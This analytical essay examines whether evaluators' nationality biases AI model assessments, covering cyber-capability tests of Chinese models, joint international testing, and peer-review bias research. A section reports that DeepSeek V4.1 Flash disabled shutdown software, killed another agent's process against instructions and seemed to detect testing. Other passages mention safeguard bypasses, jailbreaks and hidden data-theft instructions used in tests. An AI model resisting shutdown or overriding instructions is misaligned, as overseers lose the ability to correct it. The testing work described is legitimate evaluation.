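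On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it and before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. The main one was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an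 average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In the simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI took as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The two institutes issued one set of results, so the test cannot show whether British and American staff working separately would have reached the same numbers.

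### One benchmark in three countries

The cleanest comparison is of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which American and Japanese government bodies and Z.ai itself all ran on ExploitBench. Z.ai had no obvious wish to play down the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on exploitation benchmarks.

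Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, at first got a result that contradicted this. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the grading tool. They then changed three settings together, which controlled whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, whether it kept new reasoning in the conversation, and whether it explicitly switched on reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

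The corrected result supports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's performance, and it is close to the company's own score of about 8.70. CAISI got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed one. The three scores span about a point and a half, and the extra tries could account for much of that. The Japanese testers' settings had changed the score by far more, nearly eight points. If they had published their first result, a Chinese reader might well have attributed it to an American ally's prejudice rather than to a software problem.

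Scores for the older GLM-5.2 are even closer. The Japanese score of 3.37 is 21.0% of the maximum, and CAISI's own report gives 21.4%. The joint Kimi K3 test, in which CAISI took part, gives 24.4% for the same model, which is further from CAISI's own figure than the Japanese score is.

The gap is wider for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 32.6% in Japan and 38.1% at CAISI. Different access is a more likely cause than American bias toward an American model. CAISI tested Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's system-level safeguards switched off, so refusals were less likely to lower its score. If the Japanese institute had only the version sold to customers, the model may have refused some tasks it could have done. Nationality could still matter indirectly, by affecting who gets the unrestricted version.

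### A Chinese group's tests of DeepSeek

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called the work an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model's safety controls by a Chinese group. When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly instructed the model to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

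Fangcun also reported that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including some that gave it a chance to use blackmail. It warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so its normal behaviour might differ. DeepSeek gave the group no money or computing resources. Fangcun used the same public interface as any customer, so DeepSeek could not easily punish an unwelcome result by withholding the next model.

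These findings are as unflattering as much of what foreign evaluators have published about Chinese models. But a single report can't show how often Chinese groups find such failings and don't publish them, or how Fangcun would treat a company with closer ties to it. Researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai, so a Fangcun test of GLM-5.3 would raise a question of affiliation bias that its test of DeepSeek does not.

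Fangcun's choice of subject may also matter, because an AI agent that resists shutdown worries people in Beijing as much as in Washington. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A group in Beijing would probably find it much harder to publish that result, however accurate it was. An American body can readily publish findings on Chinese censorship, but it may be slower to build a test for political slant that favors its own government.

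### Which differences nationality could explain

The table sets out the main results. "Behind" means behind the leading American models in time.

| Evaluator's country | Evaluator | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind overall | CAISI |
| China | DeepSeek (developer) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with models about 2 months older | CAISI |
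| United Kingdom | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months behind on short hacking tasks, further on long ones | UK AISI |
| United States | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| United Kingdom | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind on short hacking tasks, nearly 7 on long ones | UK AISI |
| United States and United Kingdom | CAISI and AISI | Kimi K3 | 32.2% on ExploitBench; top American models 76.2% | Shen |
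| Japan | AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | 8.34 of 16 on ExploitBench | 日本時事新聞 |
| United States | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 9.8 of 16, best of three tries | 日本時事新聞 |
| China | Z.ai (developer) | GLM-5.3 | About 8.70 of 16 | 日本時事新聞 |
| China | Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning | AsiaOne |

The widest disagreement, over DeepSeek V4 Pro, is between an American government body and the Chinese company that sells the model. A company from any country would have the same reason to choose flattering benchmarks, so this case doesn't show whether nationality or commercial interest explains the disagreement. Fangcun's report suggests that commercial interest matters more, because the group is also Chinese but still published unfavorable results.

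Some apparent disagreements come from timing. After testing GLM-5.2, the Japanese institute reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later it published results showing that GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8. The first Japanese report and CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered different models, so the two governments' findings only appeared to conflict.

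An American bias could also push scores either way, since low scores for Chinese models reassure American companies and their customers, while high scores help those who want to restrict the models. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party used high scores in the second way. It cited the government's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and concluded that the assumed six-month American lead no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI, however, estimated that the same model lagged by six to seven months in hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

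The committees also relied on a test by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that contrast, but tests by Irregular, a firm with no rival model to sell, support its warning about GLM-5.3's abilities. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

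Chinese tests of American models would show whether the gap narrows when the evaluator is Chinese. They would be harder to carry out and to check, because the leading American models are closed. A Chinese group would have to test them as a customer, with the safeguards on, so its scores would probably be lower than CAISI's even if both groups were fair.

### What CAISI publishes and what it may withhold

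A government can also bias the public record by choosing which accurate results to release. If CAISI received a general order in June 2026 to stop publishing, the order either exempted Chinese models or did not last. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July (CAISI, 2026), and the Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. Fasano and colleagues record that it published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

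The July reports contain two small signs of caution, though both could have innocent explanations. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the published version was finished at least nine days after its stated date. Officials may have been reviewing it, or staff may have been editing it. The assessment also gives separate scores for named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For the Kimi K3 test two weeks later, as Shen noted, the institutes reported only an average score for an unnamed group of top American models. The companies may have asked for that because the institutes had tested versions with safeguards switched off.

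An order that covered only American models would be consistent with these dates. Under such an order, CAISI could publish detailed weaknesses of Chinese models but would keep its findings about American ones inside the government, alongside the classified tests that began in June. Even if every published figure were correct, readers abroad would know much more about the dangers of GLM-5.3 than about those of its American rivals.

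## Joint tests by the national AI institutes

A government that tests a model alone also decides alone which results to publish. A joint test should give it less freedom to choose, because institutes from several countries work on the same results and sign the same report. An international network of national AI institutes has published the results of three joint tests. A few institutes did most of the testing, so there was less foreign oversight than the lists of participants suggest.

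### The network

The American departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the United States was its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

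The institutes designed the exercises mainly to develop common testing methods and treated the scores as secondary. None of the three reports mentions testing a model before its release. The reports are therefore better evidence of how countries test together than of how dangerous any model was.

### November 2024: three institutes and one American model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. All three gave it GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and a request to reason step by step. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap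 to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. American staff spent extra time refining their prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two institutes gave only basic instructions.

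The American institute thus gave an American model the highest score on both tests. The prompts are a more likely explanation than home-country bias, but an evaluator can also favour a model, perhaps unintentionally, by putting more effort into its prompts. The institutes could have checked for this by testing a foreign model with the same care, but the pilot covered only Llama.

### February 2025: ten languages

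For the next exercise the network chose Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Many of the prompts were requests for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and staff of the national institutes then judged the answers in the languages they knew.

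Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The automated judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

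The French institute reviewed the French answers, including those from a model made by the French company Mistral. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which scores belonged to which model, so readers cannot check whether the French reviewers scored Mistral's model more leniently.

In a separate strand on hacking, Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on a benchmark France had developed internally, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

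### July 2025: AI agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise. The United States did not, although the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending the network's meeting that month. The list does not include Kenya, which had written some of the tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the tests of hacking.

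The fraud and leakage strand tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the request was too vague to carry out safely. In their best languages, the better agent passed 57% of tasks and the other agent passed 35%. Both did much worse than the February chat models, although the models and tasks had changed.

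Two AI judges also scored the agents and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers reported rates of 37.7% and 41.6% for Kiswahili.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the reports on all three exercises to code each member's role. This gave 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each of the first two exercises and the nine in the last. The table shows these roles. "Contributed" covers translation, review, analysis and advice, without any documented model runs.

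| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led and ran models | Contributed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
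| France | Not documented | Contributed, including a new benchmark | Ran models and wrote new tasks |
| South Korea | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed, including new tasks |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, which is not very surprising because whoever offers to lead a joint project usually takes on most of the work. The lack of any documented model runs by Kenya and Canada is more informative.

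Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm, and the lesser power to contribute tasks or translations under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access needed to run the test. An evaluator with only design authority can write a test but depends on someone else to run it.

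For a joint test in July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated software tools that an agent would need to attempt them. Some mentioned M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that many Kenyans use, so the test covered frauds that testers elsewhere might not have thought of. Singapore then ran the tasks on its own platform, supplied the scoring guide and led the analysis. Under the scoring rules, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. Kenya's reviewers, who had not set this rule, reported that the weaker agent often asked for more information instead, which made its answers hard to classify. Adan and colleagues found no document that gave Kenya the right to rerun the tasks, for instance on a newer model.

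Adan and colleagues applied the same distinction to twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing or model access never rated above "partial" independence. One team translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI's models with free credits that the company could have stopped providing. Adan and colleagues concede that the pattern results partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

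They also observe that automated scoring was least reliable for the languages of participants with the least authority, though they do not claim that one caused the other. The link looks weak. Singapore, which led the strand, wrote the Hindi analysis. In February the automated judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan co-led the language tests, and its rate of disagreement with human reviewers in Kiswahili was at most 5%. The July ranking of languages is also uncertain. Australia's chapter on Mandarin reports that one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 45% of fraud tasks and 65% of leakage tasks, but the report's main text gives 41% as that judge's highest rate in any language. Australia may have counted disagreements more strictly.

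The study relies entirely on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. An institute with no recorded model runs may have done some that nobody wrote up. The documents also don't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada is a rich country and presumably could have run models, but it worked on translating, reviewing and analysing results in Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya may likewise have decided that its staff were more useful writing phishing tasks than managing servers.

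Whether Kenya chose its role matters a great deal in judging the network's fairness to its members, but much less for the credibility of the results. Kenya could not vouch for a test it had not run, whatever the reason.

### What a multinational team could vouch for

A rule that requires a foreign evaluator could accept a joint team. CAISI, for example, might have sole access to an unreleased American model, run every test, supply the scoring software and write the conclusions, while Kenyan and Canadian staff reviewed the model's answers. The team would formally satisfy the rule, and its foreign members could confirm that the answers they read had been scored correctly. But they could not tell whether CAISI had tested the version the company meant to release or had left out some runs. A French official who distrusted CAISI would have little more reason to believe the joint report than one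 by CAISI alone.

Running some of the tests does not guarantee influence over the conclusions either. In July 2025 France tried a different model and prompt for the automated judge, and South Korea varied the models' size and settings. Seah and colleagues described this work but left it out of the main safety findings. The variations were not directly comparable with the main tests, which may justify the omission. But Singapore led the analysis, and in a more contentious test that role would let a government play down a result it disliked.

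Open-weight models make this easier to fix. Singapore put the February test data on its public platform, so another country's institute could repeat the test on Gemma 2 with its own computers and staff. No outsider can repeat the July exercise, because Seah and colleagues did not name the models. With a closed frontier model, the developer's government can also interfere, as the White House did in September 2026.

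Adan and colleagues propose giving each participant direct access to the model, the lead on at least one part of the test, and the right to publish separately. Direct access would add the most credibility, because an institute that can run its own tests doesn't have to trust the lead institute's results.

### What the members gained

Defenders of joint testing can reply that even a junior role builds skill, and that more participants will catch more mistakes. The records give some support to the claim about skill. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office have no documented model runs in February 2025, but all three ran models five months later. Kenya went from reviewing answers to writing tasks. Canada, which has no documented runs, later published its own blog post on what evaluators should disclose, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI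 measurement* (2026). But nobody measured the institutes' skills before and after, and new institutes would probably have improved anyway.

There is stronger evidence that joint testing catches mistakes. Besides correcting Singapore's mathematics score, the institutes found faults in the hacking tests of July 2025. One task gave the agent the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Local knowledge also helped, as when Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

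Nine institutes took part in the exercise, but some mistakes still got through. The analysis in the July report found that one agent, Model E, became less accurate at higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while Model F hardly changed. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error.

How the institutes divide the work also affects which errors they can find. In the pilot, three institutes ran the same mathematics test separately, got different scores and looked for the cause. The network then moved towards common settings and software, which Singapore AISI credits with saving time. But if every institute relies on one platform, a fault in it gives them all the same wrong score, with no discrepancy to investigate. In February 2025 the network kept a partial safeguard by having Australia repeat the Mandarin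 tests and Japan repeat the Japanese ones. An evaluator that repeats even a small part of a test on its own computers can catch errors that a much larger group of reviewers would miss.

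## Home-country and affiliation bias in scientific peer review

AI evaluators have published too few comparable tests to show whether they favour models from their own country. Scientific peer review provides a much larger record of experts judging each other's work, and several publishers and funders have let social scientists study it. These studies found that reviewers are slightly kinder to authors from their own country and considerably kinder to people they have worked with.

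### Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript

*Geographical diversity of peer reviewers shapes author success* (Dumlao and Teplitskiy, 2025) examines whether reviewers favour papers whose corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal, comes from the reviewer's own country. It analyses 204,718 submissions made from 2018 to 2022 to 60 journals run by Institute of Physics Publishing.

A simple average can't answer this. If American physicists write better papers than most, and editors tend to send those papers to other Americans, then American reviewers will give American papers high marks even if they are perfectly fair. Dumlao and Teplitskiy therefore compared reviewers of the same manuscript. Suppose a paper from China goes to one reviewer in China and one in Italy, and only the Italian recommends rejection. The paper's quality cannot explain the disagreement, because both of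 them read the same paper. The Italian may just be strict, so the comparison also has to allow for how each reviewer treats other papers. In symbols, for manuscript *i* and reviewer *j*,

y<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + ψ<sub>j</sub> + δm<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a rejection. The term μ covers everything about the manuscript, including its quality, ψ is the reviewer's usual leniency, and ε is chance. The term m is 1 if the author and reviewer come from the same country and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of sharing a country.

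Dumlao and Teplitskiy estimated that effect at 4.78 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.78). Their conference abstract on the same data, *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, defines a positive review as any recommendation other than rejection, so a demand for heavy revision counts as positive.

Sharing a country would change the reviewer's recommendation in about one review in 21, but the proportional drop in rejections depends on how often reviewers reject papers. If foreign reviewers rejected 40 papers in every 100, same-country reviewers would reject about 35, or about an eighth fewer. If foreign reviewers rejected only 20, same-country reviewers would reject about 15, or nearly a quarter fewer.

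Only 14.67% of first-round reviewers came from the author's country, so this favour raised the overall share of positive reviews by about 0.7 percentage points. Authors from countries with many reviewers gained the most. About 30% of American authors' reviewers were American and 27% of Chinese authors' reviewers were Chinese, rates eight to nine times as high as in less well represented countries with similar incomes.

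### Hiding the authors' names

Institute of Physics Publishing also began to let authors hide their names from reviewers. Authors who choose anonymity may differ from those who don't, for example because they expect prejudice, so a direct comparison of anonymous and named papers would mislead. But the publisher introduced the option in stages, in random order, so chance decided which authors had it. Having the option made anonymity more likely. Dumlao and Teplitskiy used only this random variation to estimate the effect of anonymity, a method called instrumental variables.

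Anonymity did not clearly change how much reviewers favoured authors from their own country. On a conference poster, Dumlao and Teplitskiy reported a change of 0.67 points (p = 0.0742). If anonymity had no effect, a change at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Even if the change is real, it is small compared with the same-country effect of 4.78 points.

Perhaps reviewers could still tell where a paper came from. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, studied a theoretical computer science conference that revealed authors' names only after reviewers had submitted their first reviews. Most reviewers said they had not known who the authors were and could not guess. After seeing the names, reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, though some may have had other reasons. However, a country is easier to guess than a name, and a physics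 experiment may contain more clues than a mathematical proof. Same-country reviewers may also have liked something in the paper itself, such as a familiar method, and hiding the names would not change that.

### Where the country effect weakens or disappears

The biology journal eLife received 23,876 submissions between 2012 and September 2017. Among papers that reached full review, the acceptance rate was 10 percentage points higher when at least one reviewer or the handling editor came from the senior author's country. But American papers did well in general, and 88% of them had an American reviewer or editor. The difference fell to about five points when American papers were excluded, and was no longer detectable when British papers were excluded too. The acceptance rate for French papers was 23 points lower when a reviewer or the editor was French, although that figure comes from only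 204 papers. Reviewers at eLife discuss each paper and reach a joint decision, so the acceptance rates do not show whether a paper was accepted because one reviewer favoured it or because it was good.

Link (1998), in *US and Non-US Submissions*, found that American reviewers at the medical journal *Gastroenterology* in 1995 and 1996 were more generous to American papers than foreign reviewers were. The two groups gave nearly identical recommendations on foreign papers. Link put all foreign reviewers in one group, so a Japanese reviewer of a French paper counted the same as a French reviewer of it, and any favouritism by foreign reviewers towards papers from their own countries would have been hard to detect. The foreign reviewers showed no bias against American papers, which they ranked slightly above foreign ones, although this difference could have been due to chance.

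Reviewers seem to favour authors from their own country even when they sign their reviews. On F1000, a platform that publishes reviews under the reviewers' names, *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?* (2019) reports some same-country favour in 16 of the 20 countries with the most articles. The study compared different articles, so it is weaker evidence than the physics study.

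Apart from any home-country bias, reviewers may think better of work from rich countries in general, wherever they live themselves. In an experiment by Harris, English clinicians rated the same research summaries twice, once with a rich country as the source and once with a poor one. According to *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, the rich-country version scored only 1.35 points higher out of 100 for strength of evidence, a difference that chance could explain. If such a bias favours American AI companies, a foreign evaluator could easily share it.

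### Loyalty, shared methods or better knowledge

Researchers pay more attention to work from their own country, so same-country reviewers may simply share the author's interests and methods. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) measured this attention by taking the share of a country's citations that come from its own researchers and subtracting that country's share of the world's publications. Every country in the sample cited itself more than its share of publications would predict, by 15.9 percentage points for the United States and 42.3 for China. These figures make it plausible that reviewers know their compatriots' work better, although a citation isn't a judgment of quality.

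The best test of these explanations comes from grant review. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) studied 37,073 applications to the European Research Council, a large public funder of basic research. About four panel members score each proposal from 1 to 5 before the panel meets. Like the physics study, the paper compared scores for the same proposal, but it also had data on each person's citizenship. In the first round, project scores rose by 0.056 points when reviewer and applicant shared only a country of work, 0.075 when they shared only a citizenship, and 0.164 when they shared both.

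An evaluator's nationality and the country where it is based may both bias its findings, so a nationality rule that covered only one of them could miss part of the bias.

To test whether shared tastes explained the country and citizenship effects, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's most-cited papers. They also controlled for co-authors and matching research topics. The effects did not change. To test whether better knowledge explained them, they looked at the spread of scores. A reviewer who knows more about an applicant should spot hidden weaknesses as well as strengths, and so give more very low and very high scores. Compatriots gave more of the highest scores but no more of the lowest. Sharing only a citizenship raised the chance of a perfect project score by 1.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.7%.

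This makes simple favouritism more likely but doesn't prove it. Foreign reviewers might mark down applicants from universities they have never heard of, in which case a compatriot who knew the university would give higher scores without being biased. Loyalty to compatriots also doesn't explain the physics result well, because hiding the names should then have helped. The bias may have different causes in the two settings, since grant panels judge the applicant's record as well as the project.

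Home-country bias can affect who gets funding. Having one more panel member who shared both country and citizenship with an applicant was associated with a 1.0-percentage-point higher chance of funding, against an average of 14.2%. This is only a correlation, because each proposal gets a single panel decision, so there is no second decision to compare it with.

### Co-authors, colleagues and famous institutions

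Personal ties have a larger measured effect. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that selects papers for scientific validity and not importance. They used co-authorship to measure how close each reviewer was to a manuscript's authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of them was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two, and everyone else was three or more.

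Among first-round reviewers of the same manuscript, former co-authors scored it 0.42 points higher than reviewers three or more co-authorship links away, on a four-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The difference was 0.23 points in a statistical model that also allowed for the reviewers' prominence. In a similar model, co-authors had a 7.1% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

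Teplitskiy and colleagues doubt that this is mainly nepotism. PLOS ONE accepted about 70% of submissions and had no limit on space, so favouring a friend's paper gained little and kept no other paper out. Reviewers two steps away from the author also gave higher scores than more distant ones, although they had little reason to do the author a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that people who work in the same circles belong to the same "school of thought" and agree about what counts as good science. They cite a physics committee on which one member asked for more reports because the original referees formed "a mutual admiration society".

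But more than half of the 0.23-point difference is between direct co-authors and people two steps away, so personal favour could still explain a good part of it. The scores also don't show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh, and the same is true for compatriots and foreigners.

The table compares personal and national ties where the measures are similar. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite the Swedish result from a 1997 study by Wennerås and Wold.

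| Tie between reviewer and author | Setting | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | 60 Institute of Physics journals | Rejection 4.78 points less likely | Dumlao and Teplitskiy |
| Former co-author, compared with three or more steps away | PLOS ONE, neuroscience | Rejection 13.3 points less likely | Teplitskiy and colleagues |
| Same country of work and citizenship | European Research Council grants | 0.16 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5 | Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub |
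| Same institution | Swedish medical fellowships | 0.22 points higher on a scale of 0 to 4 | Teplitskiy and colleagues |

The co-author effect on rejections is nearly three times the country effect, but the true ratio could be smaller because the figures come from different fields and the co-author figure compares the two ends of the network. For grants, a shared institution has about a third more effect than a shared country and citizenship, although the Swedish study is much older. All four results suggest that personal ties matter more. The country effect isn't just a by-product of those ties, since it remained when Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub controlled for co-authorship.

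Journals may also favour scholars from the university that houses them. Inside Higher Ed describes a study by Yaniv Reingewertz and Carmela Lutmar of 1,684 articles in four political science journals. They reasoned that if a journal holds its own university's scholars to a lower standard, the articles it accepts from them should attract fewer citations. In *World Politics*, housed at Princeton, articles by Princeton authors averaged 80 citations on Google Scholar, while articles by other authors averaged about 105. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and editors may have chosen the articles because they suited the journal. The gap also can't be converted into a chance of rejection, so it is little help in comparing this favouritism with the country effect.

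Prestige can sway reviewers who have no tie to the author. For a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and institutions. Two reviewers from each group read each paper. Those who saw the names were more likely to give a positive review to papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) reports the strongest evidence for companies, with a p-value of 0.002. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so this result can't be ranked against the country effect. The journal version of Shah's paper, *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design.

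Tomkins and Heavlin (2017), in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, describe effects of institution and fame in their experiment but mention none for country. Dumlao and Teplitskiy list that experiment among earlier small-sample attempts to detect same-country favouritism, so it is weak evidence that no such favouritism exists.

Hiding authors' identities from reviewers seems to reduce prestige bias more than nationality bias. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* found that when reviewers of medical conference abstracts could see the authors' details, they accepted 51.3% of abstracts from highly prestigious American institutions and 32.6% from other American institutions. When the details were hidden, they accepted 38.8% and 29.0%. The gap fell from about 19 percentage points to 10, and some of the remaining gap may reflect better work at the prestigious institutions.

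### From reviewing papers to testing models

The best nationality rule depends on why reviewers favour work from their own country. If the cause is loyalty, either excluding domestic evaluators or including foreign ones could counter it. If the cause is shared methods, the evaluation needs someone who uses different methods, and nationality is only a rough guide to that. AISI and CAISI work so closely together that a British test could repeat an American blind spot that a second American group would catch. If compatriots understand the work better, an exclusion rule would remove the best-informed evaluators. An inclusion rule is safer while the cause remains uncertain, because it adds a foreign view without losing the domestic one. However, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub point out that World Trade Organization panels exclude panellists from the countries in a dispute.

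Peer reviewers judge merit, whereas AI evaluators mostly measure behaviour. This should make bias smaller in AI evaluation, because a model either completes a hacking task or doesn't. But reviewers can disagree even on a narrow question. PLOS ONE reviewers judged only validity, and their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI evaluators also have to choose the tasks, write the prompts and decide how worrying the results are. The first joint test by national institutes suggested that extra work on a prompt can raise a model's score. Test scores probably leave less room for national bias than peer reviews do, but a judgement about whether a company could lose control of its AI agents leaves about as much.

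National stakes, however, would usually make favouritism stronger in AI evaluation than in peer review. A physicist in Lyon gains almost nothing when a French colleague's paper is accepted, but an American official testing an American model may care about exports and military advantage. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub note that competition between compatriots could weaken or even reverse favouritism. If the official's own government will use the model, the official may also want to find every flaw but prefer not to publish them.

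The same stakes could make a foreign evaluator too harsh. The foreign reviewers in Link's study had no reason to want American gastroenterology to fail, whereas a Chinese evaluator might gain from making an American model look dangerous. We therefore can't estimate such a rival's bias from journal peer review. Umpires and sports judges are a closer comparison because they can help their own country win.

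National bias would also affect a larger share of results in AI evaluation than in physics peer review. About one in seven reviewers for the physics journals shared the author's country, whereas most evaluators with early access to American models are American, so even a small bias could affect most of the published findings.

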